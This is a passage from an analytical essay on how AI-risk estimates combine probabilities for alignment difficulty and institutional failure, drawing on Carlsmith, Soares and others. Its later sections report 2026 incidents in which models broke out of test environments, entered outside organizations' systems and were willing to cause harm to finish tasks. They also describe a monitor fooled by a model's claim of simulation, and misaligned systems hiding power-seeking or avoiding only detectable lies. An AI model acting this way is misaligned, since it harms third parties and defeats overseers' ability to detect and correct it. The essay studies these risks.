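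Carlsmith's numbers illustrate how large this error could be. If each premise could be true only when all the earlier ones were, the six unconditional probabilities would be the figures in the last column of Carlsmith's table, which fall from 65% to 5.1%. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 38,000. The correct answer is the last figure, 5.1%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. Few people would believe a result as low as 1 in 38,000, but someone who misread only one or two premises in this way would get a more plausible number and might not notice the mistake.

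### When a conditional number describes today's world

An estimate can also have the right labels but numbers that don't fit them. Critics said this of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which estimates the chance that advanced AI arrives, not the chance of catastrophe. The paper defines transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and it splits the arrival of such AI by 2043 into ten steps.

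The first five are technical and industrial. Someone invents the algorithms (60%), finds a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%), and gets the cost of running it below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker (16%). Industry then produces good, cheap robots (60%) and enough chips and electricity (46%). In the other five, progress avoids being derailed by regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). The first group multiplies to 1.1% and the second to 38%, which gives 0.4% overall.

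Allyn-Feuer and Sanders covered institutional response mainly in their regulation step, and they made its probability conditional. They expected the odds of regulation to "rise massively" once AGI existed, as people began to fear for their jobs and governments for their security. They acknowledged that using unconditional probabilities was one way that multiplying probabilities could go wrong, but said they had not made this mistake. As evidence, they listed several numbers they had adjusted to account for the earlier steps. For instance, they had raised the risks of war and engineered pandemics, and assumed that chip factories would be built far faster than at present.

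The 30% risk assigned to war was the easiest figure to criticize. Much of it came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. But the step before the derailments assumes that chip production has grown enormously. One critic argued that Taiwan would probably matter much less then, so the risk should have been lower. The critic also pointed out that heavy regulation would slow down algorithms and hardware, so if both had arrived on time, regulation had probably been lighter.

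A third objection was that if the first five steps had only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the cases where they did, they would probably happen just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that the last five steps were not meant to come after the first five. The first group gave the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derailed it, and the second gave the chance that nothing would derail it in a world otherwise on course. On that reading the multiplication is valid and the timing objection fails. It doesn't justify the war figure, because a world on course for transformative AGI would still be building chip factories rapidly. Sanders conceded that their odds for Taiwan might depend too much on where chips are made today.

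Correcting the derailment probabilities could not have changed the estimate much, because even with no risk of derailment it would have been 1.1%. The estimate is low mainly because of the first five steps, where dependence could matter much more, since better algorithms would also help with learning speed, running costs and robots. If those five numbers were marginal probabilities, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they are conditional, which would make 1.1% correct. The critic doubted that they had allowed enough for a common cause, and the calculation can't show whether they had.

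Forecasts of AI progress have since moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, both about a year and a half earlier than their previous ones. The forecasters acknowledge that many researchers expect a longer wait. Such AI would mainly affect the first two of the ten steps, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 60% and 40%. It wouldn't by itself produce robots or power stations, and 2043 is still a long way off. The 0.4% now looks much too low, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have misjudged single steps, so this is weak evidence about how well they handled the conditioning between steps.

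### A tree that leaves both premises out

Another way to avoid multiplying marginals is to divide the future into cases that can't overlap. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an online tool that does this. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, users split the possible worlds into two groups at each branch of a tree, say how likely each group is, and give the probability of catastrophe within it. The first split is between worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't. The overall probability is then a weighted average of the two groups, like the one that produces P(F) from the failure rates in hard and easy futures. So the tree does condition its numbers. Each branch also displays two figures, one for the world as a whole and one on the supposition that the branch above it is true, which makes the two hard to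 confuse. (The team describes the branches as independent, but means that they don't overlap. In the sense that matters for multiplication they are strongly dependent, since learning that one is true rules out the other.)

But the tree has no branch for how difficult alignment is or how institutions respond. Its later splits cover whether the danger comes from one AI system or several, whether a dominant system has any internal model of catastrophe, and whether it expects to cause one. Two readers who commented on Herrington's post raised both missing questions. One wanted to know how likely current alignment techniques are to keep working and how likely governments are to take extinction risk seriously. The other said the things that mattered most were a strong treaty banning AI development and the difficulty of alignment. Users have to combine these factors on their own when they choose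 a probability of catastrophe for each branch. Anyone who does so by multiplying two general impressions will make the original mistake of treating the factors as independent, and the tool cannot detect it.

The tool's treatment of uncertainty reintroduces the assumption of independence. Users can enter a range instead of a single number, and the recommended setting draws a value from each range separately, thousands of times, to show how much the final answer varies. This treats an error in one number as unrelated to errors in the others. But a user who is too pessimistic about one branch is likely to be too pessimistic about the rest, and the true spread is then wider than the tool reports. Carlsmith tried a similar exercise on the six premises. Setting all of them low or all of them high moved the answer between about 1% and 40%. Random sampling gave a narrower range, but Carlsmith warned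 that it did not capture certain sorts of correlation.

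## Is the shortcut safe if difficulty and institutional competence are unrelated?

Someone who multiplies the marginal probabilities could reply that the two premises are independent. How hard it is to align an AI system depends on how machine learning works, and how well governments and companies perform depends on politics, so learning about one seems to reveal nothing about the other.

Carlsmith comes close to this view in an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if the early stages of an argument like Carlsmith's come true, some underlying force is probably making the later stages more likely too. Carlsmith agreed and suggested some candidates. But he added that variables like "absolute alignment easiness"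 seem "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with the quality of civilization's response, so his best candidates were "more epistemically-flavored". This remark is probably the best defence of the shortcut, though Carlsmith wasn't defending the multiplication of marginal probabilities, since his own premises are conditional.

A metaphysical correlation is one between facts in the world. Carlsmith later gave examples of the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which training methods lead AI systems to scheme (roughly, to hide their real aims) and how much performance developers give up by keeping a system's reasoning readable. Neither seems to have much to do with how well a legislature works. An epistemic correlation is one between somebody's beliefs, and it can exist even when the facts those beliefs concern are unconnected. Risk analysts make the same distinction.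 *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates "objective" dependence between events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between estimates of their probabilities.

The shortcut can give the wrong answer even if Carlsmith is right that difficulty and competence are unrelated in the world. This point does not depend on whether hard alignment would itself change how institutions behave.

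### Competence is a trait, but failure is an outcome

Institutions already have some level of competence before anyone knows how hard alignment is, but whether they fail also depends on that difficulty. The same government, with the same competence, might cope with an easy problem and be overwhelmed by a hard one.

Time is a convenient measure of both alignment difficulty and institutional competence, and some AI policy proposals already use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much time they would leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's own head start two to nine months. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the AI Futures Project's own Plan A as roughly a decade of slower development to allow more time for alignment,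 among other things. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the alternative the plan's proponents fear is "just a single year".

Suppose alignment needs 2, 4, 8 or 16 years of preparation, all equally likely. Suppose also that institutions secure 1, 3, 6 or 12 years, equally likely and independent of how many alignment needs, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. Institutions fail if they secure fewer years than alignment needs, and alignment counts as hard if it needs 8 or more.

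| Years needed | 1 secured | 3 secured | 6 secured | 12 secured | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fail | cope | cope | cope | 0.25 |
| 4 | fail | fail | cope | cope | 0.50 |
| 8 (hard) | fail | fail | fail | cope | 0.75 |
| 16 (hard) | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1.00 |

Alignment is hard in 8 of the 16 combinations, so P(H) = 0.5. Institutions fail in 10 of the 16, so P(F) = 0.625. But they fail in 7 of the 8 hard combinations, so P(F|H) = 0.875. The joint probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375, while multiplying P(H) by P(F) gives 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125.

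The years needed and the years secured are independent here, as the defence requires. Institutions have a one-in-four chance of securing 12 years in every row. But their chance of failure rises from 0.25 to 1 as the need grows, because 12 years would be enough in the first three rows but not in the last.

The columns show the failure rate falling as institutions secure more time, from 100% with one year to 25% with 12. Like these column figures, Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover average over how hard alignment might be. They range from 7% under the best plan to 75% under the worst. Anyone who thinks that having more time lowers the risk should also think that needing more time raises it.

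Structural engineers make a similar comparison. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a structure fails if the load on it exceeds its resistance, and the two are independent. Resistance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so the probability of failure is about 0.27%. The same figures imply a probability of about 0.13% when the load is at its average of 20 and 1.4% when it is 28. The heavier load makes failure about ten times as likely, even though it is no evidence that the structure is weak.

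The shortcut would be exact if institutions always did either too little for any version of the problem or enough for every version. Suppose they secure either 1 year or 20, with equal probability. They then fail half the time in every row of the table, so P(F|H) and P(F) are both 0.5. An estimator might believe something like this, for example that the great powers will either sign a strict treaty or do nothing. For the shortcut to be exact, that belief must rule out every intermediate response, such as a six-year delay, that would be enough for some versions of the problem but not others.

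### What a premise about competence leaves out

The defence also works if F stands for a fixed level of competence instead of failure. For example, if the second premise is that institutions secure fewer than six years, it is true in two of the four columns in every row, so its probability is 0.5 whether or not alignment is hard. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the correct probability that alignment is hard and institutions secure fewer than six years.

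The product is too low, because the probability that alignment is hard and institutions fail is still 0.4375. The product leaves out three hard combinations in which institutions secure six years or more but still fall short (6 years against a need of 8, 6 against 16, and 12 against 16). Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the second premise were that institutions secure fewer than 16 years, it would be true in every combination, and the product would be 0.5. That is too high, because it includes the combination in which institutions secure 12 years and need only 8.

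A premise about competence alone doesn't establish that institutions fail. The argument also needs a premise about how likely institutions of that competence are to fail when facing a hard problem, and it has to allow for failures by more competent institutions. Carlsmith made a related point in response to Soares, who had sketched an argument that humanity will survive only if alignment is fairly easy *and* the research culture is competent. Carlsmith replied that a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem.

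Carlsmith's 2025 definition of competence, as the range of problems that civilization would survive, avoids this problem. In the table, institutions that secure six years succeed if alignment needs 2 or 4 years, but not if it needs 8 or 16. That range can be independent of how hard alignment turns out to be, because the actual problem is compared with the range only to determine whether civilization fails. Carlsmith warns that a single scale of competence is a simplification, since a strategy that works on one version of the problem may not work on another. He also complains that many approaches to alignment seem to imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". Under such a plan, P(F|H) is close to 1 however competent the institutions are.

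His remark is also about absolute difficulty, whereas H compares the effort alignment requires with the effort developers would supply, so it depends on developers as well as on the technology. Soares uses an even more relative standard. He expects alignment, though not uniquely difficult, to be too hard to finish between the time the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. That interval depends partly on rival companies and governments. If they shorten it enough, alignment becomes "hard" in his sense even though the technical problem is the same. Someone who uses "hard" this way can't rely on absolute difficulty being independent of institutional quality.

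### How one person's uncertainty links the premises

Even if alignment difficulty and institutional failure are independent in the world, an estimator's beliefs about them can still be dependent if the estimator is unsure which general picture of the future to believe.

Imagine someone who gives 50% to a pessimistic picture, on which H and F each have a probability of 0.9, and 50% to an optimistic one, on which each has a probability of 0.3. Within each picture the two are independent. (These numbers are illustrative.) Both marginals are then

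(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6

and their product is 0.36. The joint probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the pessimistic picture and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the optimistic one, and the average of those is 0.45.

The calculation is right because every future belongs to exactly one of the two pictures. To find the probability that both premises are true, we can work it out within each picture, weight it by the probability of that picture, and add the results. Write w for the probability of the pessimistic picture, h₁ and f₁ for the probabilities of H and F on it, and h₂ and f₂ for their probabilities on the other. If H and F are independent within each picture, the averaging rule is

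P(H and F) = w × h₁ × f₁ + (1 − w) × h₂ × f₂

The shortcut averages first and multiplies afterwards:

P(H) × P(F) = [w × h₁ + (1 − w) × h₂] × [w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂]

Multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first leaves

P(H and F) − P(H)P(F) = w × (1 − w) × (h₁ − h₂) × (f₁ − f₂)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 0.45 and 0.36. The gap disappears if the estimator is certain of one picture, or if both pictures give either premise the same probability. It is negative if the picture that gives H a higher probability gives F a lower one. If one picture gave 0.9 to H and 0.3 to F, and the other gave 0.3 to H and 0.9 to F, both marginals would still be 0.6, but the joint probability would be 0.27.

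The chain rule also gives 0.45, and it shows where the dependence comes from. If the estimator learns that alignment is hard, the probability of the pessimistic picture rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9)/0.6 = 0.75, because hard alignment has a 90% chance on that picture and only a 30% chance on the other. The probability of institutional failure is then (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.75, and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Institutional failure has become more likely than its original 0.6 because the estimator now gives more weight to the pessimistic picture, not because hard alignment makes institutions worse.

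Nuclear engineers have a name for this, the state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with two identical valves, using figures from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. The system fails only if both valves fail to open. Engineers don't know the exact failure rate of this type of valve, but their average estimate is 1.5 in 1,000. Squaring that gives about 2.3 in a million for both. The correct average is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high, because if the true rate is worse than expected for one valve, it is worse for the other as well. In symbols, with X as the unknown rate and E meaning "the average of",

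E(X²) = [E(X)]² + the variance of X

Both pictures follow the same formula. A number that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09. The square of the mean is 0.36, and adding the variance gives 0.45.

US nuclear regulators let analysts skip the full calculation in certain circumstances, but only if they can show that this correlation is unimportant, according to guidance quoted by EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute. Drouin and colleagues add that the effect shrinks as plants collect separate data on different uses of a component. Estimates of AI risk could improve in a similar way if they drew on separate evidence about alignment and institutions. Someone who bases both judgments on trust in the same group of commentators has a lot of reason to revise one when surprised about the other. They would have less reason to do so if they judged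 alignment from laboratory results and institutions from the history of arms control.

Carlsmith thinks that reasonable people can have "significantly uncorrelated uncertainties" about whether alignment is a problem and whether humanity will fail at it. That may well be true of some people, but an estimator can't tell from the two marginal probabilities whether the uncertainties are correlated. Two marginals of 0.6 could come from one settled picture, which gives a joint probability of 0.36, or from the two pictures above, which together give 0.45.

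### Carlsmith's candidates for a link

In reply to Soares, Carlsmith named three things that might make the premises correlated. One was "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", a reference to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues both that alignment is extremely hard and that humanity is responding badly. This link is purely epistemic. If alignment turned out to be as hard as Yudkowsky says, many people would take his view of institutions more seriously. How much more depends on why he was right. Good general judgement about how complicated projects go wrong would carry over to institutions fairly well, and much better than a good understanding of machine learning would.

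Fast take-off, the second candidate, means that AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. It is harder to describe as merely epistemic. With less time, developers are more likely to fall short of the research that alignment requires, and governments are more likely to act too late. Take-off speed can therefore link H and F in the world even if it has no effect on absolute difficulty. Soares also expects AI systems to pass quickly through the stage at which they could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and had been considering revising his fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power, to reflect a closer correlation with damage on that scale.

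General civilizational incompetence makes institutional failure more likely, and it may also make H more likely if it leads developers to put less effort into safety than they would in a more careful civilization. In Carlsmith's 2025 essay, the general health of a society affects both its progress on safety research and its ability to restrain AI development. But incompetence doesn't always increase the risk. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith pointed out that some reactions people might call incompetent could help, such as a strong public backlash to a small accident or instinctive suspicion of a strange new technology. Clumsy, overcautious governments might therefore be less likely to fail than governments that are merely slow.

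(The opacity of AI systems is another candidate, though it brings its own risk of double counting.)

Carlsmith advises turning any factor that drives a correlation into a separate premise. In his example, if Donald Trump's chance of winning a presidential nomination depends mainly on whether he is a very effective campaigner, forecasters should estimate how likely that is, while allowing for the possibility that he wins without being one. He suggested treating Yudkowsky's views similarly, by directly estimating how likely it is that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about the risk.

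In the example with two pictures, the new premise is that the pessimistic picture is correct. The argument then has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.405. The optimistic picture adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, for a total of 0.45. An estimator who adds the premise but forgets the optimistic picture misses a tenth of the risk here. If the pessimistic picture had a probability of 0.1, each picture would contribute 0.081, and the estimator would miss half the risk.

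The added premise makes multiplication safe only if H and F are independent once we know which picture is correct. They usually won't be when F means failure at the actual task. The example of years needed and secured shows this if we add two pictures. On the pessimistic picture, the chances of needing 2, 4, 8 or 16 years are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the chances of securing 1, 3, 6 or 12 years are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On the optimistic picture, the probabilities in each list are reversed. If the pictures are equally likely, each number of years needed still has an overall probability of 0.25, as does each number of years secured.

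P(H) is again 0.5, and P(F) is now 0.60, so the product of marginals is 0.30. Multiplying within each picture and then averaging gives 0.35. The true joint probability is 0.445, close to the 0.4375 of the original example, which had no pictures. With these numbers, comparing the years secured with the years needed corrects most of the error, and separating the pictures adds little, partly because institutions already fail in seven-eighths of the hard combinations. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* reports a similar result for a small model of an industrial accident. Dependence between the events and dependence between the estimates both mattered, but where the events were dependent, that effect was likely to overwhelm the other.

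## Would institutions do worse or better if alignment were hard?

In the example of years needed and years secured, institutions behaved the same way however hard alignment was, and failed more often on hard problems only because those took longer. Real companies and governments might react to the difficulty. If difficulty weakens their response or leaves it unchanged, the dependence is positive, and multiplying the marginal probabilities understates the risk. A strong enough response to difficulty would make the dependence negative, so multiplying would overstate the risk.

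Institutions would have to respond very strongly to offset the added difficulty. In that example, they fail 37.5% of the time when alignment isn't hard, and 87.5% of the time when it is hard and takes four times as long. If they notice the difficulty and secure twice as many years as they otherwise would, their failure rate on hard problems drops to 62.5%, which still leaves the dependence positive. They would have to secure four times as many years to do as well as they do on the easier problems, and more than that to make the dependence negative.

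### How difficulty could weaken the response

Safe systems may cost more to build, or be less capable, than riskier versions of the same systems. Carlsmith calls this disadvantage the "alignment tax". If alignment is easy, the tax is close to zero, and even a careless company has little reason to build the riskier version. If alignment is hard, developers who build the safe version fall behind those who don't. A company that would test for longer if its lead were secure cuts its testing short, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Some cautious companies may refuse to cut their testing, but then the least cautious developers may end up with the most capable systems. The tax also makes it harder to use well-aligned AI to contain misaligned AI.

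Competition doesn't always erode safety. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. Carlsmith uses this example to warn against trusting abstract models of races. The alignment tax does the most damage where AI developers face no similar pressure to maintain standards.

If alignment is hard, experts can also disagree about what the evidence shows. Hardly anyone will knowingly release a system that obviously misbehaves, so the misaligned systems that reach the public will mostly be ones that did well in testing. Good test results could therefore come from an aligned system or from a misaligned one that behaves well under test. Developers will disagree about which they have, and the optimists will be the ones who deploy. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder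 who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction.

Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all rely on the same flawed test and always err together, the chance is 10%. Positive dependence lowers the risk here because one error is enough for disaster and shared errors are concentrated in fewer futures. When alignment isn't hard, there are fewer dangerous systems to approve by mistake.

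Disagreement slows governments down as well. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on research into more powerful AI would require decision-makers to believe that the danger is extreme and outweighs the benefits, and then to coordinate with rivals who gain by continuing. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in a 2024 interview that industries had yielded to the state in the world wars because people understood there was an emergency. "Right now, we don't have an emergency," he added. Giving up AI also gets harder while governments wait for agreement, because people keep building it into the economy and their own lives.

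The last reason to expect a worse response is that failures may stay hidden. A regulator can't recall a product without evidence of a defect. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice. The number of reported incidents could therefore fall while the danger grows, and people might conclude that the early problems came from a lack of intelligence. (The opacity of AI systems is one cause of hidden failure, and it also makes alignment harder in the first place.)

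### How difficulty could strengthen it

A warning incident is a visible, survivable failure of an AI system that could prompt institutions to act. Carlsmith expects some warning incidents if alignment is hard, because weak systems are more likely than strong ones to misbehave where people can catch and correct them. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws, and governments might sign agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be impossible.

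Nuclear power is one precedent. Accidents contributed to a large reduction in its use in countries like the US, and Carlsmith thinks that reduction may have done more harm than good. He also believes that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear proliferation than has occurred. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident could make a ban more likely by convincing people who doubted the danger and by giving rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused the accident. Larger accidents make a ban more likely, but those large enough to guarantee one are also less likely to happen. A ban is also more likely if an AI system clearly caused the accident and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Otherwise people will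 blame human error or assume that a small correction is enough.

That last condition gives a reason to expect negative dependence. If alignment isn't hard, developers can fix the fault and rightly carry on, but if it is hard, their fixes keep failing and each accident becomes harder to pass off as a simple mistake. The same accident could therefore be more likely to lead to a ban when alignment is hard.

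A fix can also appear to work when it hasn't. In Carlsmith's example, developers penalize a system for lying, and it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. The problem then looks easier than it is.

The amount of harm something causes does not predict very well how institutions react to it. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Three Mile Island accident injured nobody but had a big effect on US reactor construction, whereas air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Carlsmith cites climate change as a less encouraging precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus was forming in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021.

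A strong reaction also may not be enough. More attention to alignment doesn't guarantee a solution, and the harder the problem, the longer any restrictions have to last. None of the precedents Cappelen and colleagues give has held back a technology for anything like the thousands of years they consider.

### Would the world waste a warning?

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares described COVID-19 as a 10 trillion dollar warning about pandemics. He bet that it would lead neither to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, nor to permanent facilities for making vaccines quickly. He thought a civilization that can't stop gain-of-function research is unlikely to restrain AI, because the research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend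 it, while AI has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. He also expected people to explain away an AI accident by saying that the system was too stupid, which would make a smarter system sound like the remedy.

Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research "fairly compelling", but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island changed how countries treated nuclear power, even though both were far smaller disasters than COVID-19. He then imagined a much worse case, in which a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. Carlsmith could readily imagine that leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster.

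According to a summary of his reply, Soares agreed that this might be enough, but didn't expect it to happen. He thinks an AI system is unlikely to be capable of killing 50 million people but not everyone, because the range of capability between the two is so narrow. So for the most severe incidents, they disagree more about whether one will happen than about how people would react.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how people would react to milder warning signs. Soares imagines a company that finds its AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans stop appearing, and goes ahead. Carlsmith expects a much bigger reaction to literal plans for extermination, but is less sure about the reaction to less blatant bad behaviour.

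Whether institutions would do worse or better if alignment were hard matters more for Carlsmith's estimate than for Soares's. Soares puts the chance that alignment is hard at about 95%, assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070, and the chance of catastrophe in that case also at about 95%. Those numbers are so high that treating alignment difficulty and institutional failure as independent can't change the result by more than about 5% of its value in either direction. Carlsmith's shorter argument puts the chance that alignment is hard at 35%, so treating them as independent there could understate the risk almost threefold.

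### How visible would a hard problem have to be?

We can sort the futures in which alignment is hard into two groups. In visible ones, the dangerous faults cause warning incidents while there is still time to act. In hidden ones, they don't. Suppose, as an illustration, that institutions fail with probability 0.3 if a hard problem is visible, 0.9 if it is hidden, and 0.4 if alignment is not hard. If v is the share of hard futures that are visible, then

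P(F|H) = 0.3v + 0.9(1 − v) = 0.9 − 0.6v

This equals 0.4 when v is 5/6. The dependence is positive when v is lower and negative when v is higher. The next table shows the results when P(H) is 0.5.

| Share of hard futures that are visible | Failure rate if alignment is hard | Product of marginals | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
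| 5/6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.15 |

Assuming independence understates the risk by 12.5 percentage points if every hard problem is hidden and overstates it by 2.5 points if every one is visible. At least with these numbers, an estimator who is unsure about visibility has more reason to worry about understating the risk.

For other failure rates, the share at which the dependence changes sign is

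(rate if hidden − rate if not hard) / (rate if hidden − rate if visible)

Someone with more faith in warnings might lower the failure rate for visible problems from 0.3 to 0.1. The dependence would then be negative if the problem were visible in more than 5/8 of hard futures. But if the failure rate when alignment is not hard were 0.2, as in the table of 100 futures, and the other two rates stayed at 0.3 and 0.9, the formula would give a threshold of 7/6. A share cannot exceed 1, so the dependence would be positive even if every hard problem were visible.

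The dependence is negative only if institutions do better when alignment is visibly hard than when it is easy. Doing better than they would have without a warning isn't enough. Institutions could do worse with an easy problem if it made everyone complacent and a careless company released a misaligned system that it could easily have fixed. A rate of 0.4 implies that this happens often. That is probably too high, because developers produce fewer dangerously misaligned systems for institutions to stop when alignment is easy.

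Five-sixths is also a large share, since alignment can be hard partly because ordinary testing misses the faults. Dividing futures into visible and hidden is a simplification too, because in a single future some faults might show up early while the most dangerous ones stayed hidden.

### The incidents of 2026

Carlsmith's 2021 list of possible warnings included AI systems breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorized access to resources. Both happened in 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which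 the UK government's AI Security Institute found in its own testing and reported on 4 August.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of its three incidents and a fourth found since. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In July the company had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, but it now judged the models' behaviour misaligned. They had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic considered this more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

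These incidents were unlikely to lead to a ban by the standards of Cappelen and colleagues, because they were small and human error was an obvious explanation. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

The authorities did react. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands to each company ran to 50 pages and covered safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic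 said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Its AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

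It isn't clear how far existing law covers incidents like these. The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers to be transparent and reduce risks, and since 2 August the AI Office has been able to enforce those rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, while some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. In the US, the FTC is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which covers matters as different as misleading users and billing.

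These responses are some evidence against Soares's prediction that civilization will waste every warning. Two major authorities began asking questions within months of incidents that did far less damage than COVID-19. But both were still gathering information in early December, and an investigation doesn't correct anything until it changes what companies build or release. Meanwhile, by September, Anthropic had newer models in use than the ones involved in the incidents. The incidents were also far too mild to test Carlsmith's prediction about a disaster that kills 50 million people.

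### Why visible incidents reveal little about hidden ones

The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a set that should have been included. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. That is fairly reassuring about this kind of failure at this company. But the initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a system that behaved well because it suspected a test might leave none.

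Other safeguards did less well. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the situation was a simulation.

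Anthropic also built a simulated version of that incident. The model involved took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement may be real, and Anthropic has some evidence that more alignment training contributed to it. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the trials can't show what these models would do if they believed the consequences were real.

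A list of incidents contains only the failures that somebody found, so it is poor evidence about how many remain. Suppose an estimator initially thinks that half of hard futures are visible. To raise that share to five-sixths, they would need evidence five times as probable in visible hard futures as in hidden ones. The incidents of 2026 are much weaker evidence, because clumsy failures would probably be found even in a future where the most dangerous faults stayed hidden. If such incidents had a 90% chance of occurring in visible hard futures and a 60% chance in hidden ones (these numbers are also illustrative), the visible share would rise only from 50% to 60%. P(F|H) would fall from 0.60 to 0.54, still well above the 0.4 at which the dependence changes sign.

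The incidents don't show whether alignment is hard either. A badly configured test and a reckless model could both occur even if developers could then fix the recklessness with a few months of ordinary work.

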